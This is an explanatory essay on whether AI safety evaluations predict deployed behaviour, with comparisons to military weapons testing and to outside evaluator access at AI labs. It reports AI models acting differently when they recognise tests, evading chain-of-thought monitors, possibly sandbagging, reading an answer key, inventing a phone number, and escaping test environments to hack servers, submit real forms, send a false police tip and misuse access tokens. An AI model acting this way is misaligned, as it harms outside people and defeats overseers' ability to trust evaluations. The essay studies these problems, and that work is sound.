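Researchers can also measure whether behaviour changes with context without assessing whether the model recognises a test. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers about 32,000 runs of six models. Whether a prompt resembled a test or real use predicted changes in refusal rates more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. These correlations don't establish what caused the changes, but they suggest that an evaluator who only reads a model's reasoning would miss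 some of the ways context affects its behaviour.

### Same scores, more awareness

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, so counting its remarks about being tested is a less reliable way to measure evaluation awareness.

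Evaluators can't tell from similar scores alone whether the new model behaves as well as the old one. It may behave equally well, with test recognition making no difference, or it may behave worse in real use but recognise more of the tests and behave well in those.

Zvi leans towards the pessimistic reading and suspects that the model also did less than its best on biology tests. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. One outside evaluator found large improvements in biology and another found a mixture of gains and losses, possibly because they set different tasks.

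### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a quantity that would settle such questions. An evaluator chooses a behaviour, such as deleting files without permission, and gives the model the same tasks in two sets of contexts. One set resembles tests and the other resembles deployment, or real use. The contexts may differ in their instructions, tools and incidental cues, but the evaluator scores the behaviour by the same rule in both. If P_T is the rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D the rate in deployment-like ones, the Evaluation Differential is

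ED = P_T − P_D

A negative differential is worrying for a harmful behaviour, because the model does more harm in use than in tests. For a useful skill, a positive differential means that tests overstate how well the model will do. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could refuse dangerous requests equally often in tests and in use, but report its mistakes more often in one than in the other.

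The formula doesn't include a model's awareness of being tested, and a differential can arise without it. The AI Security Institute found that scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. If testers mostly ask questions and users mostly make statements, sycophancy will differ between tests and use even if the model never recognises a test.

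An average score can't reveal the differential, which is how much more often a model shows a behaviour in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones. Suppose an evaluator takes half the runs from each kind of context and publishes the overall average. A model that shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones has an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ and a differential of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that shows the behaviour half the time in every context also has an average of ½, but its differential is ½ − ½ = 0.

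The average doesn't even show which context produces more of the behaviour. A model that never shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and always shows it in deployment-like ones would also average one half, with a differential of −1. More runs would only make the average more precise, as with more missile shots at Kwajalein.

An evaluator who has tested a model in both kinds of context can solve this problem by publishing the two rates separately. But many tests include no deployment-like contexts, so their scores measure only P_T and leave P_D unknown, however many runs they include.

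### A ceiling that fails

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example with hypothetical numbers. A model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10 per cent of cases in deployment. If the differential (the test rate minus the deployment rate) is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 5 − (−20) = 25 per cent of cases in deployment, two and a half times the claimed maximum.

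Even a much smaller differential could break the ceiling, because any value below −5 points would push the rate in deployment above 10 per cent. To support the developer's claim, evaluators need evidence that the differential is no worse than −5 points, but they don't need to know its exact value.

The paper also defines a standardised version, which divides the differential by the typical spread of the scores so that researchers can compare different behaviours. In the example it is about −0.6, usually considered a medium-sized effect. This version can mislead for rare behaviours. If a model did something disastrous in 0.1 per cent of test runs and 1 per cent of real ones, the standardised figure would be only about −0.1, although the behaviour was ten times as common in real use. The paper recommends reporting the plain difference as well.

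### Which claims survive

A claim that a model can do something still holds if the model behaves differently outside tests. If a model has written a working exploit in a test, it can write one under those conditions, whatever it does elsewhere. Evaluators still have to describe correctly what the model did. Opus 4.6 got the right answers on the affected BrowseComp questions by finding the answer key, so those answers are not examples of successful research.

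If a model may behave differently when it is being tested, test results are weaker evidence of how often a behaviour occurs in real use. If the model makes a false statement in 5 per cent of test runs, evaluators can't assume that the rate in use is also 5 per cent. The test rate can still set a limit if they know whether the test makes the behaviour more or less likely. For example, if a test makes a harmful behaviour more likely than real use would, the test rate is an upper limit on the rate in use.

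A claim that a bad behaviour stays below a maximum rate can hold in tests but fail in deployment, as in the scheming example, and so can a claim that a good behaviour stays above a minimum. Suppose a developer promises that its model will refuse at least 95 per cent of harmful requests, and the model refuses 98 per cent in tests. The promise is false if the refusal rate is more than 3 percentage points lower in deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider deception the behaviour most exposed to this problem, because a model that deceives people has the most reason to hide it when it recognises a test.

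The case for testing models without safeguards assumes that the model does its best, but a model that recognises a test may hold back. If it did, the test can't establish that the model is unable to help make a weapon. Alarming results are therefore generally more reliable than reassuring ones, though an attack in a simulation that the model recognised may be an exception.

### Measuring the differential

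A model that often recognises tests doesn't necessarily perform differently on them. Claude showed signs of awareness on 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems, but this might not have affected how well it solved them. To find out, Anthropic would have to measure Claude's success on matching tasks that look like ordinary work. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the published results include no such comparison, so they class the differential on this benchmark as undetermined.

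Matched tasks are hard to construct. If the deployment-like version is also easier, the difference between the rates will partly measure difficulty. The paper suggests having people guess which set each task came from. If they can tell, an evaluator can list the differences between the sets and remove them one at a time to see which ones affect behaviour. Even if they can't, the model may still notice a difference they missed. Tasks taken from real work can also look artificial when evaluators replay them, and OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in such replays than in the original traffic.

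Real use also varies a great deal. A programmer with a thousand files and a teenager with a homework question give a model very different contexts, so an evaluator needs several deployment-like test sets and may get a different result from each. A developer could choose a favourable set, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to challenge the choice.

Evaluators need many runs to detect whether a rare behaviour occurs at different rates in testing and deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of test-like runs and 0.2 per cent of deployment-like ones. Evaluators would need about 11,500 runs of each kind before a difference of that size exceeded the usual 95 per cent margin of error. With a few hundred runs of each, they would probably see at most one or two cases of misbehaviour and learn almost nothing about the difference.

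Some tests have no counterpart in real use. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. Evaluators can make the scenario more realistic, but they can't collect ordinary conversations in which this happens, so they can't measure how much Claude's behavior in the test differs from its behavior in deployment.

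The method still needs a trial. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to three incidents that developers had made public, including BrowseComp and the anti-scheming training, but none of the published accounts contained both rates. They propose a full study with a leading developer as the next step.

### How a model differs from an inspected unit

A model that behaves better in tests resembles an Air Force wing that spends months preparing for an inspection. The wing, however, needs that time to prepare, so a surprise inspection helps reveal how it normally operates.

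An AI model can recognise a test from the text of the task and respond differently straight away, without advance notice. The equivalent of a surprise inspection would be a test that the model can't distinguish from real work, which is much harder to arrange than an unannounced visit.

Preparation also changes the wing, sometimes for the better, as when it corrects its training records. A test normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so any good behaviour that depended on recognising the test does not carry over to ordinary users. And the wing's people know that they are preparing, whereas a model's behaviour may change because of a turn of phrase unrelated to testing.

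Evaluators do have a great advantage over inspectors, because they can give identical copies of a model the same task in a test-like and a deployment-like context, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. An inspector can't compare how the same wing performs on the same morning with a year's notice and without any.

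## How well do pre-release AI tests predict behaviour after release?

Even a realistic test only imitates deployment, so evaluators eventually have to compare their results with real use. The direct way is to predict before release how often a model will misbehave, then count how often it does after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

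### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people have already had with an earlier model:

1. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. They remove the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
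4. A grader, which is another AI model with fixed instructions, counts how often each known misbehaviour occurs. The researchers freeze these rates as their forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviours in real conversations with the new model.

For example, someone may have spent six messages planning a holiday with GPT-5.2 and then asked it to check a train time. The researchers would give GPT-5.4 the whole exchange, ending with that question, and see whether it looks up the time or makes one up.

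The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. Of the 20 behaviours it tracked, eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes, but worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

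Real conversations also give a model few signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. The model labelled nearly all the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests.

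### More often or less often?

Before a release, developers want to know whether the new model will misbehave more or less often than the old one. OpenAI normally tests this with prompts chosen to be difficult, taken from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

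Simulation has a clear lead, but the sample is small. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models gave an unsafe answer to any prompt, so the test could not detect a change. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and simulation got all four right while the difficult prompts got two. A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 cases, including those with small changes, matter too. Simulation was right in 20 of them and the difficult prompts in 16.

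The forecasts were also fairly close to the actual rates. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours in each of three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the paper give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

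### Forecasting no change

Repeating the old rates is the obvious forecast to beat, much as a weather forecaster ought to do better than someone who always says tomorrow will be like today. To compare the two, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast share of replies that show the behaviour, and q is the actual share. The penalty is smallest when p equals q and grows as the outcome becomes more surprising given the forecast.

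For GPT-5.4, simulation had a lower penalty than a forecast of no change on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Simulation did better when rates changed more, coming closer to the actual rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

A few behaviours show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

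| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation did best on misstated tool results, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This behaviour was 21 times more common than forecast. The average penalty depends heavily on the most common behaviours. Simulation did worse than the no-change forecast overall, but it would have done better if fabricated facts alone were excluded. Excluding tool results instead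 would have made the gap much wider.

The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI could add a safety margin to each forecast, but covering calculator hacking would require multiplying every forecast by 21, which would make almost any model look alarming.

OpenAI accurately describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly before they saw the results. The researchers filed forecasts before release, on 6 March 2026, but the main analysis uses new ones that they filed on 20 April, after improving the simulation and the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected two mistakes in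 the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made simulation look worse. They say that its remaining advantage over the difficult prompts should not count as a confirmed result.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the older conversations it uses differ from those people have with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations once the model was in use. The model and the conversations now matched real use, so any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. They then compared this result with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to see how much the choice of conversations mattered.

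The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the system ChatGPT users reach, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year. But the improved version still needs to be compared with real use, because it may have other faults.

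Comparisons between models can also remain accurate despite a fault in the environment. If the simulation halves the rate of some behaviour for both the old model and the new one, it will still show which has the higher rate. This may be why the method was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself. For example, it correctly predicted an increase in extremist content with GPT-5.4, but the simulated rate rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, while the real one rose from 0.8 to 4.6.

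Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests that read or change files, and a web search today won't return what it did in March. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services.

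To check the result, the researchers showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The simulated one passed as real 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. The simulated misbehaviour rates could still be wrong, because a detail that the third model overlooks could affect the model under test. But when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, the rates were also close to the real ones.

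### What the sample leaves out

The main study covers only part of OpenAI's business. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers who use the models in their own software, people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Codex, temporary chats, and conversations with file attachments. It also covers only the versions of GPT-5 that reason before they answer. A hospital that builds its own product on GPT-5.4 would learn little from these rates about how the model will behave in that product.

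Rare but serious harms are a bigger omission. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case. In a billion real conversations, there would be about a hundred. OpenAI therefore continues to use attacks by expert testers and other targeted tests, and calls simulation a complement to them.

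New kinds of misbehaviour are hard to forecast too. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers ran the automated audit only after release, but it would have found the behaviour beforehand. This was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in this traffic over the four releases, so the audit has been tested on only one case, a fairly common behaviour. Old conversations may also give a new model no chance to misuse an ability that its predecessor lacked.

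The same grader counts misbehaviour before and after release, which weakens the comparison with real use. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception both times, the forecast will still look accurate. The grader also reads the models' written reasoning, so it could miss more if future models reason less openly.

People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT data. A related analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found much larger errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use. WildChat contains little tool use, and about two thirds of the conversations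 they sampled had no more than two user messages.

### A test that made models look worse

A later OpenAI study covers some of the coding work missing from the main study of simulation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a fixed test called "Respecting Warnings" with how they behaved in similar situations in real Codex sessions. All six did worse in the test than in real sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so each had a negative Evaluation Differential for a good behaviour.

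The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5 to 24 per cent of real sessions. A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have affected its success more than whether it noticed the test. When a model guessed correctly that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

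OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use. As with simulation, the test was more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one would fail. Developers can therefore use it to choose the safer of two models, but not to decide whether that model is safe enough. The article also says that replayed work can still look artificial if the simulated tools' responses are inconsistent with each other.

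### One long task in the real world

Deployment simulation mostly tests one reply at a time, but people increasingly give AI agents jobs that take days. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend giving agents a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world, and reading the logs closely instead of calculating a score. They argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate ability, because tasks precise enough to grade automatically are also easy to train for. Benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent that could do the job may be blocked by a CAPTCHA. In the evaluations they propose, people may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

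In the CRUX project's first test, researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw with its own computer and accounts. The coding was meant to be easy. The researchers wanted to see whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review process it didn't control.

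The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Apple's rules or a software crash accounted for four of these. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the researchers had given it. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

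Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking. The logs revealed this, but the successful outcome alone would not have. The researchers had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple also approved the app even though it had a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot.

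The result is well documented, but it comes from a single run and shows only that the task can be done. The researchers had already fixed faults in the set-up during two dry runs that stopped short of submission. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to deal with a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to repeat and can't be used to rank models. The tests are meant to give early warning, and the team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it because agents might soon flood the store with apps. That warning can be checked against later use. By the time of the paper, Apple's reviews seemed to have slowed, but developers were still publishing far fewer apps than at the peak in 2016.

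### When a test reaches real people

The CRUX team intended its agent to deal with Apple's real reviewers, but in other tests agents have acted on real systems without their developers' approval. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic later concluded that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

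Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a wider set of cases that Anthropic reported on 9 October. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run its own commands there. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

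Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and the police system had marked the tip as spam. But the tip was sent on 18 July and Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, even though the company had a complete record of what the model did.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. These changes protect outsiders from the tests but make the tests less like the work customers give Claude, which often involves the live web. Anthropic could use saved copies of websites, but any that respond differently from the real sites would introduce the same kind of flaw that spoiled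 some of OpenAI's forecasts.

The incidents are also unusually good evidence of how the models behave, because the websites were real. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's online map and used them to query data that normally costs money. While working for a researcher at Anthropic, the same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying. The model therefore behaved much the same way in a test and in ordinary work, though two cases are too few to estimate how often it does this.

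### Auditing the record of real use

Real use can be an unreliable check on a test, because people have to collect and interpret the evidence. The US Army had trouble with both after the 1991 Gulf War, in which it used Patriot missiles against Iraqi Scuds. The Patriot's project manager said that it had succeeded against 70 per cent of the Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, its April 1992 testimony to Congress, found that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it.

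That September GAO published a fuller audit. It found strong evidence that the Patriot had destroyed its target, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud, in only about 9 per cent of cases. It found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close, in another 16 per cent. Neither figure is a success rate, because Patriots may have destroyed other Scuds without leaving proof. The Army had not collected data on performance during the war, so nobody could say how well the Patriots had done.

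A small team from the Patriot programme office and related organisations produced the Army's assessment. The team also counted some ambiguous signs as successes. Scuds often broke up in flight and landed with unexploded warheads, sometimes when no Patriot had been fired at them. Evaluators needed to compare engaged Scuds with unengaged ones, just as OpenAI needed to compare its forecasts with an assumption of no change.

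The opposite claim also rested on doubtful evidence. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) examined a professor's conclusion that Patriots had not destroyed a single Scud warhead. The professor relied heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews, but such footage is poorly suited to judging interceptions because the two missiles could close by about 100 metres between frames.

Other weapons besides the Patriot also had reported records that looked better than the data. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) concluded that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. An official who used those claims to check the weapons' earlier tests would have overestimated the tests' accuracy.

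AI developers have far better records than the Army did, since they can store the full text of millions of conversations and grade them all in the same way. But they share the Army's other problem when they use their own automated graders to judge their own models. Having people regrade a random sample of the conversations, without knowing the forecast, would show how often the automated grader is wrong.

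The war also exposed a fault that short trials would have missed. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that made tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours and was looking for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Army officials had learned of the loss of accuracy from Israeli data two weeks earlier. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

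## Who checks the evidence, and what is published?

The Army's account of the Patriot's success in the Gulf War came largely from the office that managed the program. A second opinion is useful even if nobody suspects that office of lying, because whoever sets the conditions of an event, counts the trials or writes the report makes many small choices. These choices can inflate the result even when each one is defensible.

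Suppose a missile would hit 60 per cent of its targets in realistic conditions. The organisers hold the trials in good weather, which raises the rate to 75 per cent, or 15 hits in 20 shots. A scoring conference then excludes three of the five misses because of faults on the test range, which leaves 15 hits in 17, or 88 per cent. The summary gives the 88 per cent without mentioning the weather, so its readers can't work back to 60 per cent. If they knew about the weather, the 20 shots and the reason for each exclusion, they could at least see that the rate in use might be much lower.

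An independent tester has less reason than a company testing its own product to make choices that favour the product. Disclosure lets other people find such choices, whoever made them. Independence and disclosure each partly make up for a lack of the other. But readers have to take an independent verdict on trust if the evidence is secret, and a company that reports openly on its own product still decides what to test.

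### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, which Congress had created to supervise weapons testing independently, to drop all functions that were redundant or that the law did not require. He also cut its staff and ended its contractor support. Published figures for the staff cut differ because they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Before | After | Cut |
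|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, including military | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorised civilian positions, added up by division | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Authorised civilian positions, as a single total | 126 | 30 | 76% |

Defense News took the figures of 94 and 46 from Hegseth's memo. The division figures come from a GAO table that excludes military staff. If GAO's 30 civilians are among the memo's 46 people, the other 16 would be military staff and perhaps the one remaining senior executive. The total of 126 comes from Military Times (2026), which reported on the same GAO audit. The gap between 126 and 89 is unexplained, though the larger figure may include posts that were already gone by May. On any of these counts, the office lost at least half its people.

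By January 2026 it was back up to 45 civilian positions. The cyber programme had nine of its former ten positions, but the land warfare division had only five of nineteen.

DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. Its oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. The drop of 92 overstates the loss of scrutiny, because some programmes left after they finished testing, merged with others or ended. DOT&E removed others because it decided they no longer needed its oversight. Even so, the remaining staff have more to do, with nearly four programmes for each civilian position by January, up from about three before the staff cuts.

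DOT&E's oversight is thinnest for the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway that lets the services develop and field weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 of these efforts, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of them. The law requires DOT&E to oversee programmes that will cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion to buy, but the middle tier falls outside the office's formal mandate. Many of the other 95 or so efforts may be too small to need oversight. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, worry that the services could choose the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

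GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Action officers had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and stopping a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. Much of this evidence comes from people whose own office had shrunk. GAO found a greater risk of undocumented faults but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one. This is only mildly reassuring, because an audit is unlikely to find a fault that nobody documented.

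Hegseth's memo projected savings of more than $300 million a year. He later defended taking more risk in buying weapons because it would get them to troops sooner. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton staff could not oversee critical programmes. The Sergeant York cost $1.8 billion before its cancellation, about six years of the projected savings even without adjusting for inflation, so the office would not need to prevent many failures of that size to pay for itself.

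Anonymous sources gave Defense News another explanation. They said the final provocation was DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defence system, because officials feared that testing oversight would slow the project and raise its cost. One said the office had been told that the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". If this is true, supporters of Golden Dome helped weaken the office that would have judged it. Hegseth gives no such reason in his memo, and the account is hard to check because the sources are anonymous.

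Congress told DOT&E to explain within 60 days of its 2026 spending law how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office missed that deadline and had still not reported by May.

### Twenty-five years of test reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, closed public access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that readers now need a military access card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon said it closed access because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

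This concern has some basis. One year's report might mention that a radar performs poorly in a certain mode, and another year's that the repair is late. An analyst once needed months to connect such details across hundreds of programmes, but a language model can now do it quickly. However, the old reports had been online for years, so any intelligence service that wanted them has had time to save copies. The restriction covers both old and new reports, but it can protect the new ones much better.

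The public has also lost access to a second source on the F-35. Earlier in 2026, defence officials labelled GAO's annual audit of the aircraft "Controlled Unclassified Information", which blocked its release for the first time in more than 20 years. Much of what outsiders know about the F-35's performance after the Wasp demonstration comes from these two kinds of document. Without them, the public would have had little to compare with the Marine Corps's announcement.

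Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that the Pentagon has no authority to keep the reports from the public. He notes that the 1983 law that created the office calls for unclassified annual reports, and that a 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post them online. In August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth demanding an explanation by the 26th, according to Military Times. Henninger had told Warren at her nomination hearing that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". The Pentagon also took the reports offline briefly after the September 2001 attacks, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

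### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers now let outsiders see much more than they used to. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers investigated, but they spent only six days on site in total. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

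Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, with no access to internal Slack messages |
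| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A narrow subject for each assessor |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can challenge publicly | Confidential information, though Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
| Delay | METR's first report appeared three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication |
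| Freedom to publish | No veto over findings | Varies, with limits on some models and on what employees say |

Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that they can't share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

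OpenAI's terms are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them.

The rules on interviews could matter most. According to the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer can therefore point Apollo towards a problem, but if OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo has to find evidence of it in the records it is allowed to see. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo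 may talk to, though Apollo can ask for others.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models to examine how well OpenAI tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the company's most capable models, so the public could see a good report on the released models without learning anything about the ones that most worry researchers.

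Critics say OpenAI has broken its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objecting to the narrow scopes and limited interviews. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case, and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also consider the terms a retreat. Some of these critics have a grievance, but Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

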